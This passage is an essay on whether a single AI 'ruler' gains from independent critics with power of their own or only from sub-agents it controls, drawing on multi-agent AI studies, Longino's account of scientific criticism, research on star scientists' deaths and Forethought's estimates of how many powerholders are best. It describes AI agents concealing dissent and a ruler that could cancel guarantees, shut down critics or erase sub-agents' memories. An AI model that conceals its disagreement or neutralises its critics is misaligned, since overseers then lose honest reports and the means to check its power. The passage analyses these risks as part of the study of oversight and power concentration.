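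But people also converge for bad reasons. Most of the world uses a seven-day week because trade, empire and religion spread it, not because many peoples independently decided that seven was the right number. Moral opinions can spread in the same ways, and people who fear for their jobs may not voice their doubts. So anyone who trusts the meeting more than the copies should be able to say what makes its agreement valuable. If the reason is that its members considered more possibilities or criticised each other well, one mind might be able to do the same.

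Reflection alone may produce less agreement than philosophers expect. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a computer model of people who adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together, which is called reflective equilibrium. When a principle conflicts with an intuition, an agent in the model can ignore the intuition, put the case aside, change the principle, or allow cases to depart further from it. Every agent reached an equilibrium, but it was surprisingly difficult to get a whole community to settle on just a few. Agents could end up far apart even when they began with the same principles or had the same intuitions.

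Baumgaertner and Lassiter infer that when real communities agree, their members have probably influenced one another. That weakens the case for trusting their agreement, unless they influenced one another through good arguments. The model also suggests that copies of one ruler could end up with quite different moral views. The ruler could learn from their disagreement that its starting point doesn't settle the question, but not which copy to believe.

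A single mind can also use copies of itself as a safeguard. It could let one copy explore new values while keeping another unchanged, and compare the two from time to time. If their values increasingly differed, the mind would know that the first copy had changed, but it would still have to decide whether that copy had made a mistake or learned something important.

### If there is no single moral truth

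If no moral truth exists apart from what people value, a varied group can't bring the ruler closer to one, but there may still be facts to get right. Goodin and Spiekermann consider two views of this kind. Moral conventionalism holds that a decision is correct if the community's prevailing norms recommend it, and moral majoritarianism that it is correct if it is right from the majority's point of view. A ruler could use surveys to check its answers under either view. The jury theorem would still require voters to address the same question, but many follow their party or their own conscience instead.

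Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for each person depends on that person's own idealised attitudes. If this view is right, the ruler learns only what is valuable for the ruler, however long it reflects. A farmer might reflect equally well and reach a different conclusion, and neither would have made a mistake. Duettmann also warns against expecting everyone to converge, and favours a future in which many AIs, separated by boundaries, cooperate with and watch each other.

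Diversity then matters more for fair representation than for accuracy, which changes who needs to take part. A group looking for the truth may need only one person who has noticed a neglected objection. But if 700 of a town's 1,000 people want to stay and 300 want to leave, a panel with one person from each side doesn't represent the town. Groups of AI models look like poor substitutes, since Flechtner found that discussion made their reasoning less consistent on contested topics.

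Fair representation is also difficult because some people have terrible values. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad question whether AI should follow human preferences at all, given that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. A moral realist can say that the sadist is wrong about what matters. Someone who rejects moral truth can also give the sadist's wishes no weight, but must defend doing so by appealing to values the sadist may not share.

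A ruler that tries to represent everyone by simulating them still doesn't have their consent. Suppose a digital twin of a farmer correctly predicts that she would accept the payment for her field. The prediction is only evidence of what she would probably say, and she has to actually consent to change what the ruler may do with the field. If the ruler takes the field because of the prediction, it does so without her permission, however accurate the twin is. She also loses the chance to bargain, to talk to her neighbours first, or to give an answer no one expected.

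Predicting what people want is more acceptable when they can't be asked. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient according to what they think she would have wanted, and a ruler planning for people who are not yet born can only guess at their wishes. But the farmer can be asked. A moral realist can insist on asking her too, because one moral truth may be that people should have a say in whether they leave their homes. In that case, even a ruler with perfect moral judgement would need her answer, and she would have to be free to say no.

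## What does a reasoner with power of its own add?

The farmer has to be free to refuse because the field is hers. Her freedom might also make the ruler less likely to be wrong, but only if she can improve the ruler's thinking in a way that a sub-agent playing a farmer can't.

An independent critic seems to have four advantages. The ruler can't silence her by switching her off. She has less reason to tell the ruler what it wants to hear. If the ruler rejects her idea, she can try it anyway on her own land. And if the ruler needs something from her, it may have to answer her objections before getting it. A sub-agent has none of these by right, but the ruler may be able to give it something similar.

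### Would a sub-agent speak its mind?

People who depend on a ruler have reason to flatter it, but a sub-agent may not, because its maker can influence what it wants. The ruler can't frighten a sub-agent with the threat of shutdown if the sub-agent doesn't care whether it keeps running.

Flattery can develop without fear, though. Suppose half of the ruler's sub-agents tend to criticise embankments and half tend to approve of them. Each year the ruler shuts down 20% of the critics and 10% of the others, because the critics annoy it slightly more often, and it replaces them with copies of the survivors. After twenty years only about 9% of the sub-agents are critics, although none of them has ever changed its advice to please the ruler. An independent critic, which the ruler could not shut down, would still be there. The ruler can avoid this drift only if it stops its own opinions from affecting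 which sub-agents it keeps.

Experiments with AI models suggest that candour matters a good deal and that a ruler can increase it cheaply. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) models a team in which agents sometimes hide their disagreement and may then come to accept the answer they gave in public. Discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if agents withhold dissent at a rate below

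c* = γ / (γ + a)

where γ is the net rate at which agents correct themselves towards the right answer and a is the rate at which they come to accept an answer they have stated. If γ is 0.1 and a is 0.3, for example, the critical rate is 0.25. A team that hides its doubts more often than that can't correct a wrong majority by talking. Teams gained more from discussion when the researchers simply instructed the agents not to withhold dissent.

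A machine ruler may also be able to find disagreement that its sub-agents don't express. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of AI agents that had given in to a majority. Some still represented the premise behind their original answer while stating the majority's answer. In the Qwen models, strengthening that premise brought the original answer back. A ruler could treat this as a reason to ask the agents again, though it doesn't show that they still believed their original answer. Small details of the set-up also mattered, as one model gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't.

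Independence doesn't guarantee honesty either. A governor who wants lower taxes may flatter the ruler, and one who hopes to sell it stone may exaggerate the danger of floods. A sub-agent that shares the ruler's aims has no such reason to mislead it. So on candour alone, a ruler that really wants criticism may do about as well with sub-agents, though independent critics are more useful once it stops wanting criticism.

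### Who has to answer criticism?

Longino sets four conditions for a scientific community: forums for criticism, public standards, uptake of criticism, and equality of intellectual authority. She calls the last "tempered equality" in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), this means any perspective can in principle contribute, but those who don't engage with or respond to criticism can lose their equal standing.

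Among scientists, this rule applies to everyone. Even a famous professor who never answers objections may find that her colleagues stop relying on her claims. A ruler can apply the rule to its sub-agents by giving less weight to one that keeps repeating an argument the others have refuted. But if the ruler itself ignores objections, its sub-agents can't reduce its standing.

The other conditions (forums, standards and uptake) are easier for a willing ruler to meet because they don't require the critic to own anything, though they all depend on the ruler's continued cooperation. Longino wants people to be able to use standards and also to criticise them, by appealing to other standards or goals that they hold fixed for the time being. A sub-agent could do this by pointing out that the ruler says it wants to protect families but counts only ruined houses.

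Longino also notes that nobody criticises an assumption that every member of a community shares. Good procedures can make this problem worse, because an assumption that survives them may look well tested. Her remedy is criticism from other communities, although they may be too far away in space or time to provide it. A singleton may have no other communities, which is a reason for it to let some people develop their ideas separately.

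Those people may not need power to be useful. Once an outsider has pointed out that everyone at court expects future rain to resemble past rain, the ruler can examine that assumption. Longino doesn't require a community to abandon an assumption that lacks firm support if it doesn't conflict with the community's data, values, goals or other assumptions. The members only have to become less confident in it.

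### When critics can block a decision

A critic who can withhold approval is harder to ignore. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising AI agents on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In the first, a reviewer sent warnings to a solver, which could acknowledge a warning without changing its answer. In the second, three peers discussed a shared answer and submitted it only when all three approved.

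| | Reviewer and solver | Three peers who must all approve |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism that changed the answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Rate of successful repair after criticism | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The specialised reviewer was better at finding errors, but its team made less use of what it found. Making the solver acknowledge each criticism lowered accuracy. Putting the criticism directly into the solver's working text helped but didn't eliminate the gap. The two designs also differed in what the agents could see and how they communicated, so the need for unanimous approval may explain only part of the difference.

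All the agents in this experiment ran on the same model, and none had resources of its own. If the power to block an answer did help, it helped as a rule inside one system. A ruler could adopt the same rule for its sub-agents, but it might drop the rule when it wanted to build something they wouldn't approve.

Forcing a revision can also make work worse. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of AI agents write business reports about 43 laptops. Each laptop got one report from a team whose manager could make workers revise, up to twice, and one from a team whose manager could only comment. A panel of AI judges rated the reports from the comment-only teams slightly more useful, at 4.72 out of 5 against 4.62, and clearer. The reports from teams whose manager could require revisions had 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could",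 and took 51.5% more text to produce. Before any revision, the two kinds of team had written equally good drafts.

Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority helps when the manager can verify the work and does harm when it can only give feedback. Their experiment supports the claim about harm better than the claim about help, because authority didn't improve the accuracy of the laptops' specifications, which a program could check. The mathematics results fit the claim about help, since an objection to a proof is either right or wrong. So a governor who can halt the embankment until the ruler tests the clay may improve the plan, but one who can only demand that the ruler "think again" may just make it vaguer.

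A critic's power also adds little if nobody in the discussion learns from evidence. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) studied more than 25,000 runs by AI research agents in eight domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of their reasoning records and changed a belief because of a refutation in only 26%. Giving such an agent its own budget would let it persist in an error for longer.

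### What happens when star scientists die

Independent people don't always use their freedom to disagree. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this by studying parts of the life sciences after a leading researcher died.

They identified 12,935 elite scientists by measures such as funding, citations and prizes, and found 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The median age at death was 61. For each paper that one of these stars published as senior author in the last five years of life, they found related work with an algorithm that groups articles by content, which gave them 3,076 small subfields. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive, matched on factors such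 as the star's age and the original paper's citations.

After a star's death, publications in the subfield by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Publications by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and after five years this increase had made up for the collaborators' decline. The rise was greatest among the most cited papers. The number of articles by non-collaborators in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise.

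Most of the new authors were outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on more recent research and mostly didn't build on the star's work. The pattern also held for stars who died suddenly, which makes it less likely that the subfield was already changing because people expected the death.

Few of the stars were in a position to keep outsiders out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were mainly reluctant to challenge such an eminent person. The effect was larger for more eminent stars, with outsiders' publications rising by about 13% where the star's citations were above the median and about 4% where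 they were below it.

The star's collaborators may also have helped keep outsiders out. In the subfields of the more eminent stars, publications by outsiders rose by about 14% when few of the star's collaborators had served on funding panels, and didn't rise when many had. This is only a correlation, and subfields with powerful collaborators may differ in other ways.

The outsiders already had their own jobs and laboratories, so independence alone hadn't made them willing to challenge the star. A ruler with an excellent record might likewise discourage criticism without threatening anybody. The ruler could reduce this effect among its sub-agents by hiding which proposals are its own, which is difficult for a scientist whose work everyone knows.

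Independence did let the outsiders develop different ideas in other fields and bring them in once the star was gone. If the star had controlled every laboratory, those ideas might never have existed. A singleton would have to maintain separate places for research on purpose, and a machine that never dies would also have to arrange its own succession, for example by regularly handing a subject over to an evaluator that had not seen its earlier verdicts.

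The study doesn't show that science as a whole gained from the deaths. The newcomers didn't publish more in total, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions, and they add that a dominant figure can help a young field by giving it shared assumptions and methods, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage people to take risks.

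### How many powerholders would be best?

Forethought estimates that between 10,000 and 1,000,000 people should hold power if the aim is a near-best future. This assumes that any two of them differ as much as two randomly chosen people alive today. It also assumes that there is a correct moral view, meaning the one its author would endorse on reflection, and that on this view twice the resources can produce twice the value. The figures depend heavily on guesses, and Forethought suspects that the best number is higher than its models' estimates, partly because the models leave out fairness.

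Better thinking is only part of the case for having more than one powerholder. Powerholders whose equals disagree with them may reflect better on their values than a dictator surrounded by dependants. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between 10 and 100. Much of the benefit disappears if, instead of talking to each other, they each retreat to a private circle of friends and flattering AIs.

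A second benefit is that powerholders can champion rare values. Suppose one person in 10,000 cares about a kind of good that everyone else has overlooked but would value if they understood it. If she holds power, she can have AI systems develop the best case for it and try to persuade the others. Someone without power could in principle make the same case, but they might lack the AI labour to develop it, fear offending people they depend on, or not be taken seriously. Forethought thinks adding powerholders helps in this way until there are about 10,000.

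It stops there because of "superreflectors", powerholders who instruct AI systems to build the strongest version of every known human value system and to invent millions of new ones, looking for insights that powerholders would accept on reflection. Forethought guesses that between one powerholder in 10 and one in 10,000 would do this. It expects a superreflector to achieve everything the champions would and more.

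If that is right, simulation can replace the champions, and the argument for 10,000 powerholders rests on the need to find one who is willing to run the simulations. A singleton designed to be a superreflector would meet that need by itself.

This expectation is optimistic, however, because it assumes that AI systems can make the best case for a value that no powerholder holds, and that the superreflector will recognise a good case. AI models have so far been unreliable at representing other people, and the superreflector judges every case by its own values. An advocate who already cares about the neglected value doesn't have to recognise its importance from a summary, and she can keep arguing after the superreflector has read her case and moved on.

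The rest of Forethought's argument is about who controls resources. Forethought imagines a few "bodhisattvas", who are highly motivated to pursue the correct values, and a few "rivals", who want the same distant galaxies for something incompatible. Everyone else cares mainly about resources closer to home. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the bodhisattvas get a share B/(B + R) of those galaxies. With few powerholders, there may be no bodhisattvas. Once there are enough powerholders to include some of each kind, adding more doesn't change the expected share. Forethought estimates that this takes roughly 100,000 to 1,000,000 powerholders.

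More powerholders can also make it worthwhile to fund something that everybody values a little. Suppose each person values a coin spent on a shared good at one hundredth of a coin spent on a private project. If a hundred people each contribute a coin, they break even, and with more than a hundred, they all gain. If the fraction is m instead of one hundredth, a deal needs at least 1/m people. Forethought thinks m could be as low as one in a million, so this benefit also grows up to about a million powerholders.

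A singleton with the correct values would need neither of these benefits. They are reasons not to bet everything on one ruler's values, and they would hold even if many powerholders reasoned no better than one.

Sharing power among a small group may help less than the model implies. Forethought points out that people who seize power together are likely to have similar backgrounds. Ten employees of one AI company might provide little more disagreement than one of them would, just as ten voters who share their errors may be no more accurate than a few independent voters.

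### What dispersed power costs

Adding powerholders raises the chance that at least one will be exceptionally good, and also the chance that at least one will be exceptionally dangerous. Forethought calls someone who would destroy a great deal of value a "destroyer", and guesses that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million powerholders would be destroyers. The table shows the chance of including at least one person of each kind, using one rate from each of Forethought's ranges.

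| Kind of powerholder | Rate | Among 100 | Among 10,000 | Among 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superreflector | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Bodhisattva | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | over 99% |
| Destroyer | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 10% | over 99% |

A destroyer matters only if one actor can do enormous harm before the others can stop it. For instance, it might extort concessions by threatening to set off a physical process that would destroy the universe. Forethought thinks it's rather unlikely that anyone could do this alone, since the others could demand binding commitments before letting a powerholder leave the solar system. But when Forethought adds destroyers to the model with bodhisattvas and rivals, adding more powerholders stops being beneficial at about 10,000.

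Conflict can also waste resources when no one is trying to destroy anything. Powerholders might race each other into space and use its resources very inefficiently. On a smaller scale, if a ruler needs all five governors to agree, some sound flood plans will fail, as with the panel of seven advisers, and the towns may flood while the governors argue. A governor might also refuse a plan she knows is good until the ruler pays her more for stone.

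Separate reasoners also repeat each other's work. Five governors who don't trust one another may each pay for a survey of the same river. Some repetition is a useful check, but it can use a lot of resources. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the three peers solved 89.2% of the problems, compared with 78.8% for a single agent that could retry, but the peers generated almost thirteen times as much text.

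These drawbacks depend on what kind of power each reasoner has. A governor can try a low embankment in her own province without anyone's agreement, and if it fails, the damage is mostly local. The right to experiment is much more dangerous when one mistake could ruin everybody, and a veto is then worth some delay. A ruler that wants the benefits of independent critics might therefore give them freedom over small, reversible projects and a veto over large, irreversible ones.

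### Can a ruler tie its own hands?

The ruler could try to get these benefits while remaining the only powerholder. It might guarantee each of several sub-agents a ten-year budget to spend as it liked. It might appoint evaluators who could fund a project without the ruler's approval. Or it might choose some projects at random.

A lottery is the simplest protection against a biased judge. Suppose the ruler receives a hundred flood schemes that it considers poor, but five of them are good. If it funds ten at random, it has a 42% chance of including at least one good scheme. Over five years with similar batches, that chance rises to about 93%. The lottery works even if all five good schemes fall into the ruler's blind spot, but about 95% of the money goes to bad schemes. A lottery also can't select a scheme that nobody has proposed, and the ruler still has to recognise when a scheme has succeeded.

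The ruler can also say in advance what would change its mind. It could announce that it will stop building if more than a certain amount of water seeps under a test section. If the ruler writes the test alone, it might choose one that the embankment is sure to pass, so critics should help write it. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) describes something similar on AITRAP, a platform where AI agents record claims and challenges in a public ledger that allows additions but no deletions. The criterion for judging one claim went through four versions in three days in response to three challenges from other agents. This is a single episode, but it shows agents using published rules to make a test stricter, or at least clearer, than its author first made it.

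All these arrangements are weak if the ruler can cancel them. Suppose a new flood scheme needs ten years to show results, and each year there is a 10% chance that the ruler will lose patience and take back the money. The scheme has only a 35% chance of lasting long enough. The ruler is also most likely to cancel the schemes it thinks are mistaken, which are the ones the guarantee was meant to protect.

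A ruler might keep a promise it could break because it understands that its judgement is fallible and that its future self will be tempted to interfere. It may also worry about its reputation, since sub-agents that expect it to cancel unpopular projects will propose only popular ones. Human rulers have the same reason to keep their word. But a machine has less reason to worry about its reputation if it can erase its sub-agents' memories or replace them with new ones that don't know about the broken promise.

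To make a guarantee irrevocable, the ruler has to put something beyond its own control. It could pay the whole ten-year budget in advance to people who keep it out of the ruler's reach, or design its machines so that nobody can change the guarantee without the evaluators' consent. If the ruler could still recover the money by force, the guarantee would depend on its goodwill.

An irrevocable guarantee therefore divides power. The reasoner that holds it is no longer simply a sub-agent, because part of what it has doesn't depend on the ruler's permission. But the division can be very unequal. An engineer with a permanent fund worth a thousandth of the treasury can look for burrows for as long as she likes without threatening the ruler's control of taxes, territory or defence. The ruler could still be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

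The ruler also gives up the chance to correct a bad choice. A permanent evaluator may prove foolish, and a protected laboratory may start work on something dangerous. The ruler can limit this risk by keeping the guarantees small, ending them after a fixed term and forbidding a few kinds of project. But somebody has to interpret these limits. If the ruler alone decides what counts as dangerous, it can stop the search for burrows by declaring digging near the river dangerous to the towns.

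A protected budget lets the engineer find the burrows and show them to everyone, but it doesn't oblige the ruler to act. To do that, she would need some power over the embankment, such as a right to stop the work until an independent panel has looked at her evidence. A ruler that can't overrule the panel no longer decides alone whether the work continues.
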